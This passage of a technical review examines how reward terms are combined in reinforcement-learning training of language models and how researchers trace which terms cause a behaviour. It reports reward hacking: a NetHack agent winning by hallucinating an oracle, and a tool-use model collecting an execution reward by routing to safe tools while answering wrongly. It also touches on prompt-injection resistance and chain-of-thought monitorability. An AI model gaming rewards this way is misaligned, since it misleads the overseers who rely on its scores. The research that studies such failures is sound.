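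If a share p of answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p). It approaches zero as nearly all answers earn the reward, much like the weight that Wang and colleagues use. But it grows without limit as p approaches zero, so SAW puts most of the weight on rewards that almost no answer earns. That helps if the rare successes are genuine, but it amplifies the fault if they come from a faulty check.

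SAW's measured gains were small. On tool calls, it raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 32.6% to 33.5% with GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% with GDPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, which another model scored out of 20, it added 0.60 points to GRPO's result and 0.27 to GDPO's. With the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO without SAW was slightly less accurate at tool calls than GRPO (35.6% versus 36.3%), whereas Liu and colleagues had found the reverse on an earlier version of the same benchmark.

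### Rewards that rise and fall together

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, locate the trouble in GRPO's denominator. The variance of a sum includes the covariances between its terms. For two rewards,

Var(r₁ + r₂) = Var(r₁) + Var(r₂) + 2·Cov(r₁, r₂)

When rewards rise and fall together, the covariance is positive, the denominator grows and the advantages shrink. Hu and colleagues regard this as useful, but they object that a reward with a large numerical range can dominate the calculation. In their example, two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.98, yet the third accounts for 91% of the total variance simply because its scores spread more widely. CorrGRPO replaces every covariance with a correlation, which does not depend on range:

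Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean of R) / √(sum of all pairwise correlations)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1.

In the two-answer example, CorrGRPO gives advantages of ±0.5 whether the better answer earns one reward or both. When it earns both, the rewards are perfectly correlated, so the four correlations add up to 4 and the division by 2 cancels the larger lead. Liu and colleagues treat this as lost information, but it is compatible with Hu and colleagues' method, which counts two rewards that always agree as one. Which treatment is better depends on the rewards. Passing a syntax check and compiling are nearly the same achievement, but correctness and safety are separate ones, even if they coincide in a particular group.

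Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on programming problems with seven rewards, including valid syntax, successful compilation and passing all tests. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with CorrGRPO solved 24.1% of 228 test problems, compared with 15.8% under GRPO and 16.2% under GDPO. They also trained agents to complete tasks while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in tool output. On one security benchmark, attacks on a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 6.2% of the time with CorrGRPO and 13.5% with GRPO.

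Smaller updates may explain part of these gains. CorrGRPO multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, so it changes how strongly each prompt counts but not which answers an update favours on that prompt. The programming rewards have small weights and mostly depend on one another, which tends to make their advantages smaller under CorrGRPO than under GRPO.

### Why separate normalisation failed for Verma

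Verma also tried normalising each reward separately on the reward-hacking search agent from the previous section. The method has the same initials as Nvidia's, but Verma describes it as distinct. None of its four versions beat the existing agent, which used a single total reward with a correctness gate. The first failed, the second was unstable, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250.

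Verma argues that the separately normalised updates for correctness, grounding and cost contradict one another because these rewards move together. That cannot be quite right, because two rewards that rise together reinforce each other, and normalising rewards does not change the correlation between them, as *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) notes of Nvidia's GDPO. The contradiction more likely comes from cost, because an agent that searches more tends to answer better but also loses more points for searching.

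Suppose a careful attempt scores 0.60 for correctness and loses 0.03 for its searches, while a hasty one scores 0.40 and loses 0.01. The totals are 0.57 and 0.39, so GRPO favours the careful attempt. Normalising each term separately instead gives the careful attempt +0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for searches, and the hasty one the reverse. With equal weights, both advantages are zero, because the 0.02 difference in search penalty now counts as much as the 0.20 difference in correctness.

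The setups also differed in the number of rewards. Verma combined five, so correctness supplied only one of five normalised scores, whereas Liu and colleagues used two or three. Verma also argues that the correctness gate had already solved the problem that separate normalisation was meant to solve. But when Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers, GDPO still outperformed GRPO on AIME problems, by 57.7% to 53.3%, so gating and separate normalisation can work together. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) combines them differently, by normalising the rewards separately but preventing secondary rewards from lifting an answer that the main reward disfavours above one that it favours.

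The four failures look like a less clean negative result than Verma claims, because Verma did not measure the best scores of the first two versions and the third ran out of memory. Removing only the cost reward and repeating the comparison would be a more informative test.

Separate normalisation is most clearly useful when rewards have very different ranges. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models without reference answers, using one reward for agreement among a model's own answers and another for its confidence. When they added the rewards before normalising, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on the update as agreement. Normalising each reward before adding them corrected this imbalance, but training still degenerated around step 240. Adding a penalty that preserved variety in the model's output prevented this.

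### When the updates themselves conflict

Even with well-scaled advantages, an update that improves one reward may worsen another, because the same parameters produce both behaviours. A *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises a reward fastest. Two gradients conflict when the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees, making their dot product negative.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and one reward has the gradient (1, 0) while the other has (−2, 1). The gradients sum to (−1, 1), and a small step in that direction lowers the first reward. Wang and colleagues give the general condition that, with equal weights, a small step lowers a reward when the dot products of its gradient with the other gradients add up to less than minus that gradient's squared length. In this example, the first gradient's squared length is 1, and the dot product is −2, which is less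 than −1.

PCGrad, a method that Tianhe Yu and colleagues published in 2020 for models that learn several tasks, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other. The two gradients become (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1), and their sum, (0.2, 1.4), raises both rewards. Computing a separate gradient for every reward takes a lot of computation in large models. In tests by He and colleagues, another gradient-based method made each training step more than two and a half times as long, while SAW added less than 3%. But *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that the same interference can still affect methods that only rescale advantages, such as GDPO.

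Reward terms can conflict even when the training algorithm doesn't distort them. If correctness really does require longer answers, a training step that shortens them must reduce accuracy somewhat, and the weights on the reward terms determine how much of a reduction to accept.

### Telling a bad update from a bad objective

A failure that disappears when only the algorithm changes is not, on its own, evidence that the objective was wrong. A developer can check by scoring both trained models with the original weighted sum. If the model that behaves badly also has the lower total, the objective favoured the better-behaved model and training failed to reach it. Liu and colleagues' results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems fit this pattern. Adding the share of correct answers to the share within the length limit gives 1.12 for GRPO (0.231 + 0.892) and 1.23 for GDPO (0.294 +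 0.935).

The later methods' results are more mixed under the same calculation. Wang and colleagues report the average rewards of a 7-billion-parameter model under several algorithms, and the last column adds these rewards with equal weights.

| Training | Correctness | Length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.327 | 0.419 | 0.75 |
| GRPO | 0.296 | 0.973 | 1.27 |
| GDPO | 0.448 | 0.997 | 1.45 |
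| SAW | 0.510 | 0.927 | 1.44 |
| Saturation weights, γ = 0.75 | 0.533 | 0.923 | 1.46 |

GRPO's low sum again suggests a failure of optimisation, although the comparison is not exact because its run included an extra format reward and a penalty for drifting from the original model. The other three sums are nearly equal. SAW and the saturation weights gained correctness by giving up some of the length reward, which in effect weights the two rewards differently. A developer who prefers their results to GDPO's has therefore also learned that the objective's equal weights undervalued correctness.

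## How can researchers tell which combination of terms caused a behaviour?

When the objective rather than the algorithm causes a behaviour, researchers still have to find out which of its reward terms are responsible. The most direct method is a factorial experiment, in which they train a separate model on every subset of the terms and measure how often each model shows the behaviour. The number of models doubles with each extra term, so most researchers use methods that require fewer models, but these can give misleading results when terms interact.

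### The interaction effect

Let B be the rate of the behaviour. Two terms require four models: one trained on both terms, one on each term alone, and one on neither, which is the model as it was before this training. If the effects of the terms simply add up, then

B(both) − B(neither) = [B(first) − B(neither)] + [B(second) − B(neither)]

The interaction effect is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right:

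interaction = B(both) − B(first) − B(second) + B(neither)

In the NetHack oracle task, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games when trained on both rewards and in none when trained on either alone. If an untrained agent never succeeds, the interaction is 30 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 30 percentage points, so it accounts for the whole effect.

The formula detects any joint effect, good or bad. If the agent had found the real oracle, as it tried to do with the reworded prompt, the interaction would also have been positive. To test for a compositional failure, researchers therefore need to define B as the rate of the unwanted behaviour, such as the share of games won by hallucinating.

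### Why removing one term at a time misleads

A common shortcut is to retrain the model with one term removed from the full reward. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use tools and removed each of five reward terms in turn. Without the term for correct arguments, the model's score fell by 4.2 points on one benchmark but rose on another, which they attribute to the model making calls more aggressively. So a term can look useful or harmful depending on which behaviour researchers measure.

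A term's apparent effect also depends on which other terms remain. In NetHack, removing either the task reward or the learned reward loses all 30 points. The two losses add up to 60 points, twice the total available. If either reward had been enough by itself, removing only one would have left the score unchanged, and the experimenter might have concluded that neither mattered. The table compares these two cases with one in which the effects add up, though only the first row contains real results.

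| Case | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Sum of losses from single removals | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (NetHack) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 60 | +30 |
| Effects add up | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | −30 |

A pattern like the one in the last row occurs inside neural networks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines the parts of GPT-2, an early language model, that help it complete a sentence with the right name. Removing eleven of these parts separately reduced the model's preference for the right name by amounts that added up to 0.67, but removing them all at once reduced it by 1.30. Some of the parts were backups that took over when others were missing. Reward terms could overlap in the same way, for instance if a length penalty and a repetition penalty both discourage rambling.

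*I2C-GRPO* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that sorts alerts about attacks on computer networks. When the researchers removed the reward for useful insights, the system's F1 score, which here combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell to about 0.31 on both test sets. They warn that this drop does not measure the value of that particular reward. The remaining bonuses, for format and for asking questions, mainly encouraged the agents to ask questions, so the result shows only that training needed some reward for telling good steps from bad ones.

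The missing fourth measurement, B(neither), can change the conclusion. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports all four measurements for an agent that stores facts and skills, with a separate feedback channel for each store. The channels are not reward terms, but the same arithmetic applies. Out of 600 attempts, the agent succeeded in 379 with both channels on, 362 with only the fact channel, 343 with only the skill channel and 358 with neither. The interaction is (379 − 362 − 343 + 358)/600, or 5.33 percentage points. Switching off the fact channel lowered the success rate by 6.00 points and switching off the skill channel lowered it by 2.83, but switching off both lowered it by only 3.50. The two single removals could not have shown that the skill channel helped when the fact channel was on but hurt when it was off.

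Verma proposes using ablations as a lookup table for diagnosing a faulty agent. If an agent searches too much, for example, the cost term may be missing. Verma calls the table a hypothesis because several of the runs behind it are incomplete. Using the table also means assuming that each symptom has one cause, which may not hold when terms interact.

### Shapley values and interaction indices

A rule that always divides the total exactly would stop the shares adding up to 60. According to *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), Lloyd Shapley introduced such a rule in 1953 as the unique fair way to divide the gains of a cooperative game. A term's Shapley value is the average change in B when that term is added, taken over every order in which the terms can be added one by one.

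If the NetHack task reward is included first, it adds nothing and the learned reward then adds 30 points. In the other order, the learned reward adds nothing and the task reward adds 30. Each reward's Shapley value is the average of its two contributions, 15, and the two values sum to the total of 30. But both values are also 15 in the other two rows of the table. A developer who saw only these values might expect dropping one reward to halve the problem. Dropping one would eliminate the problem in the first row and change nothing in the last.

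An interaction index keeps the information that Shapley values average away. For each pair of terms, it takes the interaction effect and averages it over the possible settings of the remaining terms. With two terms there is nothing to average, and the index is +30, 0 or −30 for the three rows. With more terms, averaging can again hide something. Suppose that a behaviour occurs in 30% of answers only when three terms are all present. Each pair has an interaction of 0 without the third term and 30 with it, so the index is 15 for every pair, although no pair has any effect by itself. To find the joint effect of all three, one can extend the formula:

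B(123) − B(12) − B(13) − B(23) + B(1) + B(2) + B(3) − B(none)

Here the result is the full 30. Researchers already use Shapley values in language-model training, but for a different purpose. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026) uses them to share a reward among several candidate answers, and cites other work that shares a reward among the tokens of one answer. Dividing responsibility among reward terms takes more computation, because each value of B in the formula requires another training run.

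### An interaction can depend on the scale

Two terms interact when their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects, so the size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure those effects. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 1% of answers before training, 10% after training on either term alone, and 55% after training on both. In percentage points, the interaction is 55 − 10 − 10 + 1 = 36. But statisticians often use odds, p/(1 − p), or their logarithm. Training on either term alone raises the odds elevenfold, from 1/99 to 1/9. Another elevenfold increase gives odds of 11/9, or a probability of 55%. Each term therefore multiplies the odds by eleven whether or not the other is present, so the interaction is zero on the log-odds scale.

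The NetHack success rates can't be used to determine whether the rewards interact on the log-odds scale, because the log-odds of 0% are minus infinity. If each reward alone led to success once in 1,000 games, and an untrained agent succeeded once in about 430,000, the log-odds interaction would also be zero in NetHack. An experimenter who watched a few hundred games of each of these three agents would probably record a success rate of 0% for all of them.

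The choice of scale depends on the purpose. Researchers who want to know how many more harmful answers users will receive should use probabilities. Log-odds may be better for asking whether two terms act through separate mechanisms. But if a term makes a behaviour rarer when used alone and more common when added to another term, the two terms interact on either scale, because converting between the scales cannot turn a decrease into an increase.

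### The number of runs

A full factorial experiment with n terms takes 2ⁿ runs, so five terms take 32 and ten take 1,024. Noise increases the number of runs needed, especially for interactions, which are calculated from four averages rather than the two in a simple comparison. Verma estimates that detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 runs of each version. Detecting a 5-point interaction would then take 32 runs of each of the four versions, or 128 in total. Many published comparisons have far fewer. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* uses a statistical test that cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs of runs, however large the difference. With seven pairs, the minimum is about 0.016.

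Small test sets also add noise. Verma calculates that a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 16 points on 36 questions and 4.4 points on 500. When Verma retested one version of the search agent on the larger set, its score on one benchmark dropped from 66.7% to 55.6%. The margin for an interaction is about twice that for a single score, so even with 500 questions per version, the margin is still almost 9 points. The 5.33-point interaction between the fact and skill channels could therefore be due to chance, unless using the same tasks for all four versions removed much of the noise.

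Fractional designs save runs by leaving out some of the subsets. With three terms, a half-size design trains four models, one each on A, B and C alone and one on all three. The estimated effect of A is the average failure rate of the two models trained with A, minus the average for the two trained without it. Suppose A is harmless, but B and C together cause a failure in 30% of answers. The three single-term models then have a failure rate of 0% and the fourth has a rate of 30%, so the estimated effect of A is 15 percentage points. This design cannot separate the effect of A from the interaction between B and C, so it works only if such interactions are negligible. With five terms, a well-chosen set of 16 runs can separate the effects of individual terms and all pairwise interactions, but only if interactions among three or more terms are negligible.

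That assumption can fail for simple rewards. *ViRA* (2026), which studies rewards for answering several questions together, proves that the number of correctly answered triples cannot be written as a sum of functions of single answers and pairs of answers. An analysis of pairs may therefore miss an effect of a bonus that requires three things at once.

Another way to save money is to run the whole factorial experiment on a small model, or for a short time. Interactions in a small model may not carry over to larger ones. Li and colleagues found that the same mixture of rewards ruined their smaller model and barely affected the larger one. A short run can miss problems that appear later, as Verma's agent was still doing well at step 500. Forecasting the rest of a run is also difficult. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), every model trained to forecast the curves of training runs did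 worse on reinforcement learning than a rule that repeats the last observed value, and no method reliably identified failing runs in advance.

### Rewards that work only together

Interactions can also be useful. In *TIER*, Kulkarni, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions that require up to six tool calls, with later calls depending on the results of earlier ones. The reward had four terms. A format term checked that the output was readable, and an answer term checked the final result. A parsing term checked tool names, parameters and data types against each tool's specification. An execution term gave a point only if every call ran without an error.

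The researchers kept the format and answer terms in every run and varied the other two. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Calls needed | Neither | Execution added | Parsing added | Both added | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4 | 87.3 | 95.2 | 99.4 | +11.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 14.7 | 97.9 | +71.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.2 | 22.2 | 93.3 | +68.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0 | +90.0 |

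On six-call questions the pattern is the same as in NetHack, except that the result is desirable. The 90% figure needs some caution because it probably means nine out of ten. The percentages for each length match the overall scores if the test set contained only ten six-call questions. The two-call result is more reliable, since the same calculation implies 95 questions. Its interaction also remains on the log-odds scale, at about 3.2.

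On one-call questions, adding the execution term lowered accuracy by 7.1 points without the parsing term and raised it by 4.2 points with the parsing term. The training logs show that, without the parsing term, the model sent most questions to a few "safe" tools that reliably ran, and collected the execution reward while giving wrong answers, which may explain the drop. The execution term itself seems flawed, since a model trained on it alone would have the same incentive, and the parsing term apparently compensated for the flaw. A developer who added terms one at a time and rejected any that lowered accuracy would have rejected the execution term if they tried it before the parsing term.

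The experiment ran only some of the 16 combinations that a full factorial design would need for four terms, so it measures the interaction between parsing and execution only when format and answer rewards are also present. When Kulkarni and colleagues removed a term, they redistributed its weight among the others, so every removal also changed the remaining weights. The zeros reflect what the model learned from partial rewards, not what it could do. With three worked examples in its prompt and no reinforcement learning, the same model answered about half of the six-call questions.

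### Logs and weight sweeps

Logging each reward term separately takes little effort and often exposes a neglected term, but a log may contain less information than it appears to. In *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, the format reward counts only when the answer is correct, and every correct answer is well formatted. The format log is therefore identical to the log of correct answers, and would not show if the format of wrong answers improved. Logging the scores before applying such conditions avoids this problem.

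The correlation between reward terms can also change during training. Hu and colleagues trained a model to write programs with one reward for running without errors and another for passing all tests. After the first reward levelled off, the pass rate kept rising, from about 0.36 to 0.54, and the correlation between the two rewards generally rose too. A correlation measured at the start of a run may therefore not hold at the end.

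A subtler problem arises when developers use overall success to monitor the checker behind one term. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, consider a task that requires two things, such as correct format and a correct answer. They measure how well the format checker separates successes from failures by the chance that it scores a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If q is the share of failures that already have the right format, then

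measured quality = (1 − q)·(quality on format failures) + q·(quality on other failures)

As the model learns the format, q approaches 1, and the measurement increasingly depends on failures that have nothing to do with format. A perfect format checker scores only 1 − q/2. On school mathematics problems, further training raised the model's success rate from 30% to 65%, while the format checker's measured quality fell from 0.92 to 0.51. But the checker still recognised real format failures almost perfectly. Retraining it might make it worse, because the new data would contain hardly any format failures. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each checker on failures of the feature it checks, and keeping a supply of those failures for retraining.

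Sweeping the weights gives more information than switching terms on and off. *GrammarRL* (2026) trained models on different mixtures of two rewards and found that, on all three benchmarks, some mixture did better than either reward alone. But the best mixture depended on the benchmark, so a sweep on one task does not establish the right weights for another. *Motif* swept the weights for the task of maximising the game score. The agent did best when the weights on the score and the learned reward were similar, and as the weight on the score rose, performance fell towards that of an agent trained on the score alone. No sweep on this task could have revealed the trick with the hallucinated oracle. A sweep can also miss a narrow range of weights in which behaviour changes, and with many terms it takes as much compute as a factorial experiment.

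### Taking a policy or a reward apart

In 2019 Zoe Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed a way to explain a trained agent's choices by splitting its value estimates by reward term. For each term, the agent learns to estimate how much of that reward will follow an action. Because returns add for a fixed policy, these estimates add up to the total value. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, researchers subtract the second action's estimates from the first's, term by term.

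Suppose that, for the NetHack agent, eating the mold has an estimated value of 120 from the task reward and 1 from the learned reward, while going downstairs has 20 and 3. Eating scores 100 higher on the task reward and 2 lower on the learned reward, so the agent's preference for eating is due entirely to the task reward. This correctly explains the finished agent's preference, but it leaves out what the learned reward did during training, which was to make the agent good enough at the game to discover the trick. Splitting the value shows why a policy makes a choice, but researchers still need a factorial experiment to find out why training produced that policy.

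A learned reward model poses a different problem, because one network may combine several preferences without listing them. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tried to reconstruct such a reward from visible features. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on simple formulas and checked every 500 steps whether a large reward model's score rose along with the formula's. Rewarding length alone worked for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, and then the reward model's score fell. Rewarding only relevance to the question also failed. When they multiplied length, variety of wording and relevance together, the two scores rose together much more reliably, and a version with a separate formula for factual questions did best.

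Kim and Seo suggest that an earlier study found length more effective because its training runs lasted at most 400 steps, which is another reason to be cautious about short pilots. Their method can find only features that researchers think to include. A formula that tracks the reward model on ordinary answers may also differ from it on unusual ones, where exploits are most likely.

A newer method infers the features from the model's outputs. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) compares answers from different stages of training and generates written descriptions of what the reward favours. It then gives each description to the original model and keeps the one that raises the model's reward the most. This could reveal an incentive that nobody had thought to look for. However, a description of the total reward doesn't identify which term or pair of terms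 created the incentive.

### Auditing what no term scores

All the methods so far require someone to know what to measure, but compositional failures often involve features that no term scores. A behavioural audit records what the system does on the way to its result. For each question, Verma's audit records the agent's search queries, the passages it retrieved, whether its answer is based on them, and whether it changed its query after a failed search. In a sample record, the agent finds the capital of Burkina Faso but is marked wrong because it answers in a full sentence. Judging by the accuracy score alone, a researcher would think the agent didn't know the answer.

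*Motif* also measured behaviours that had no reward term of their own. NetHack players start with a pet, and most would not kill it. The agent trained on the game score killed its pet in 99.4% of games because this earned points, while the agent trained on the learned reward did so in about 33%, with large differences between runs. For the oracle task, recording the deepest level reached in each successful game would have revealed the trick, because the real oracle is never on the first level.

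An audit is most useful for supplying B in a factorial experiment, because on its own it can show that a behaviour occurs but not which terms caused it. It also misses anything the log does not record, so it helps to read or watch some complete episodes, as the NetHack researchers did.

### Predicting interactions before training

Researchers would benefit most from spotting a dangerous combination before training on it. Several papers from 2026 describe work towards this, but none of those discussed here reports predicting a failure from a combination of reward terms and then confirming it by training.

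Nadaf (2026) uses the *reward-lens* library to look for conflicts between qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, inside a reward model. The library represents each quality as a direction in the network's internal space and classifies two qualities as conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is below −0.3. It found no conflicts among four qualities in two widely available reward models, where all the cosines were above 0.3. This does not rule out a compositional failure, since two rewards can support each other in producing something unwanted. Nadaf also found that the parts of the network that appeared to contribute most to a score were not the ones that changed it most when replaced, so apparent contributions are a weak basis for predicting the effect of a change. The library includes an index of neglected qualities, but Nadaf leaves testing its predictions against a training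 run to future work.

That index draws on a theory by Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. For each quality i, they compare the weight rᵢ in the evaluation with the weight wᵢ that people would give it:

Dᵢ = λ·rᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ)

Here λ is how much the evaluation, rather than people's real aims, drives the system. For a quality that the evaluation omits, D is 1 − λ. Suppose λ is 0.5 and people value safety, style and honesty equally, with a weight of 1 each. If the evaluation gives safety a weight of 0.4, style 2 and honesty 0, then D is 0.7 for safety, 1.5 for style and 0.5 for honesty. When all qualities are equally easy to improve, the theory predicts the most effort on style and the least on honesty. But it assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it. Terms can compete for effort, but practice at one thing cannot make another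 easier, so the model leaves out the process that led to the NetHack exploit.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to forecast unintended behaviour from the training data. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) compares the gradients of different training subjects, such as mathematics and creative writing, to map where in a network training on one subject helps or hinders another. Developers could compare reward terms in the same way at the start of a run, with little extra computation. But gradients describe only the next small training step. At the start of the NetHack run, the agent had never completed the oracle task, so the task reward had no gradient to compare.

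## Which ways of combining reward terms prevent these failures?

Developers who find that reward terms interact badly usually try changing the weights first. This often helps, but some outcomes never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. The main alternatives are to multiply the terms, set limits on them, or combine behaviours instead of rewards. Each prevents some failures but not others, and those that remain most often involve features that no term measures.

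### Outcomes that no weights can select

Suppose a model can respond to a sensitive question in three ways, each scored for helpfulness and safety. Full instructions score (10, 0), a refusal scores (0, 10) and a careful explanation scores (4, 4). If the two weights add up to 1, one of them must be at least 0.5, so either the instructions or the refusal will total at least 5. The explanation always totals 4, so no choice of weights will select it. In the cleaning robot's case, equal weights did select sweeping, because its scores of 7 and 6 gave it a higher total than either extreme.

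A model that gives instructions half the time and refuses the other half averages (5, 5), which is better than the explanation on both terms. A developer who looked only at the average scores would see an improvement, yet every user would receive either dangerous instructions or a refusal. Returns are averages, so a weighted sum of them cannot distinguish a model that is always moderate from one that alternates between extremes.

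If people care about each individual answer, the reward has to combine the terms differently within each answer. Multiplying the two scores gives 0 for the instructions, 0 for the refusal and 16 for the explanation. The scores must be multiplied before they are averaged across answers, because averaging first gives the alternating model 25 and the explanation only 16.

### Terms with different time horizons

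Adding rewards step by step also assumes that every term discounts the future at the same rate. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 and a day of work earns 0.3, but the discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so delay reduces the value of play much more than the value of work.

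| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no reward that depends only on the current state and action can represent a combination of objectives with different discount factors. The proof assumes that the agent ranks uncertain prospects by their expected value and that its preferences about tomorrow's actions will be the same tomorrow as they are today. It also assumes that the combination assigns equal value to two prospects whenever every objective does. Harsanyi's work shows that, under these assumptions, the combined value must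 be a weighted sum of the separate values. It follows algebraically that the combined discount factor must equal the discount factor of each objective, which is impossible if they differ. If they are all the same, a weighted sum of the rewards works.

The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor after every step. After one day of play, the weight is 0.5 on play and 0.9 on work. Another day of play followed by work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3.00) = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, so the agent works. This adds only one number per objective to the state, but it means the first day's preferences determine the agent's choices on all later days. As a compromise, Pitis suggests gradually reducing the influence of past preferences.

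An agent optimised only for play would also play every day, so this is not a compositional failure by the test in the first section. The result matters mainly for agents that act over many steps, not for language models whose whole answer counts as one action.

### Making other terms depend on correctness

Verma's correctness gate is meant for models that collect easy points with wrong answers. The formula is

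reward = F1 + F1·σ(F1)·(other terms)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The other terms are the bonus for grounding minus the deductions for cost, redundancy and malformed searches. Their multiplier, F1·σ(F1), is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and about 0.73 when F1 is 1.

With the gate, the careful search agent from the earlier invented example beats the hasty one, which had won by 0.50 to 0.36. The careful agent has an F1 of 0.50 and a net loss of 0.14 on the other terms, so its reward is now 0.50 − 0.31 × 0.14 = 0.46. The hasty agent has an F1 of 0.42 and a net gain of 0.08, so its reward is 0.42 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.44.

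Even with the gate, a correct answer can earn less than a wrong one. A completely wrong answer earns 0, and a fully correct answer earns less than that if the other terms add up to less than about −1.37. At a deduction of 0.1 per search, fourteen searches with no grounding points would be enough to cause this. A developer who uses the gate should therefore cap the deductions.

Unlike an on-off switch, a smooth gate gives partly correct answers partial credit for good conduct. Verma prefers the smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this matters less because GRPO uses only the scores and never differentiates the reward. Verma also tried a constant gate and ranks it as the worst of four changes to the system. If the multiplier was the same for every answer, this version was a plain sum with different weights, so its failure would support Verma's view that new weights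 only move the problem elsewhere.

Gating makes learning harder on difficult questions. If every attempt at a question has an F1 of 0, all the rewards are 0 and the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO. Verma recommends preparing the model first with worked examples, partial credit or easier questions.

The deductions also disappear when the answer is wrong, because they are inside the gate. A wrong answer after twenty nearly identical searches earns 0, the same as a wrong answer after one. The reward therefore does little to discourage wasteful searching on questions that the model usually gets wrong. Moving the deductions outside the gate would discourage it, but giving up immediately would then earn more than searching and failing.

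Gating can prevent easy terms from outweighing a hard one, but it cannot correct a faulty measure of the hard one. In NetHack, for example, a gate based on success would have opened for hallucinated oracles too.

### Products and all-or-nothing rewards

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, place a product of several scores behind a gate. They train models on mathematics problems, and a wrong final answer earns 0. If the answer is correct, another model labels each step of the reasoning as useful, mechanical, redundant, a needless reversal or an error. The reward is then

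(share of useful steps) × (penalty factor) × (length factor)

The penalty factor is the product, over all undesirable labels, of 1 − λ·(share of steps with that label), where λ ranges from 0.05 for mechanical steps to 0.40 for errors. For a solution with N steps, the length factor is 1/(1 + 0.5·ln(N + 1)).

Suppose a correct solution has ten steps, of which six are useful, two are mechanical, one is redundant and one is an error. Its reward is 0.60 × 0.93 × 0.45 = 0.25. A correct solution with five steps, all useful, earns 0.53.

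Liu and colleagues object to a sum because points for brevity could make up for poor reasoning. They also reject an unrestricted product, in which one bad category could reduce the whole reward to zero. Keeping each λ below 1 prevents this. For example, the factor for errors never falls below 0.60. But the share of useful steps has no such floor, so a correct solution earns no more than a wrong one if the judge labels none of its steps as useful.

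This stage raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on four benchmarks only slightly, from 65.9% to 66.4%, but shortened the model's responses by 16%. When the researchers left out one of the three factors, accuracy fell to between 58.8% and 63.3%, lower than before the stage. The factors therefore seem to depend on one another. The researchers did not train a model on the sum of the factors, so the experiment does not show that multiplying them is better than adding them.

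Like Verma's gate, this reward provides no signal when every attempt is wrong. The researchers therefore begin with a stage that gives partial credit. If the model solves a problem in fewer than half of its attempts, they split the problem into sub-questions whose answers a program can check. A correct sub-answer counts only if all the earlier ones are correct. With four sub-questions, a model that gets only the first two right earns 0.25, and one that gets all four right earns 1. This first stage produced the 65.9% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for a model trained only on final answers. Mixing the two stages from the start produced 61.0%, so the order seems to matter.

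An all-or-nothing reward is stricter still. In *Language-Adaptive Hint Guidance*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to solve mathematics problems in the language of the question. A response earns 1 if its reasoning and answer are in the right language, its format is correct and its final answer is right, and 0 otherwise. A model therefore gains nothing by switching to English to get more answers right, or by writing fluent Thai with the wrong answer.

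The drawback of requiring an attempt to meet every criterion is that successes become rare. Suppose a model uses the right language in 50% of attempts, the right format in 80% and the right answer in 10%, and that these are independent. Only 4% of attempts would earn the reward, and 72% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success. If the reward required only a correct answer, 43% of groups would contain none.

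Fan and colleagues make successes more common by adding hints to the prompt. Each hint is a worked solution in the language of the question, shown in full at first and then cut to a shorter and shorter opening as training continues. The hints stop earlier for groups of languages in which the model already succeeds often. In a pilot study, a model that kept receiving hints earned more reward during training than one trained without them but did worse on tests, where it had no hints.

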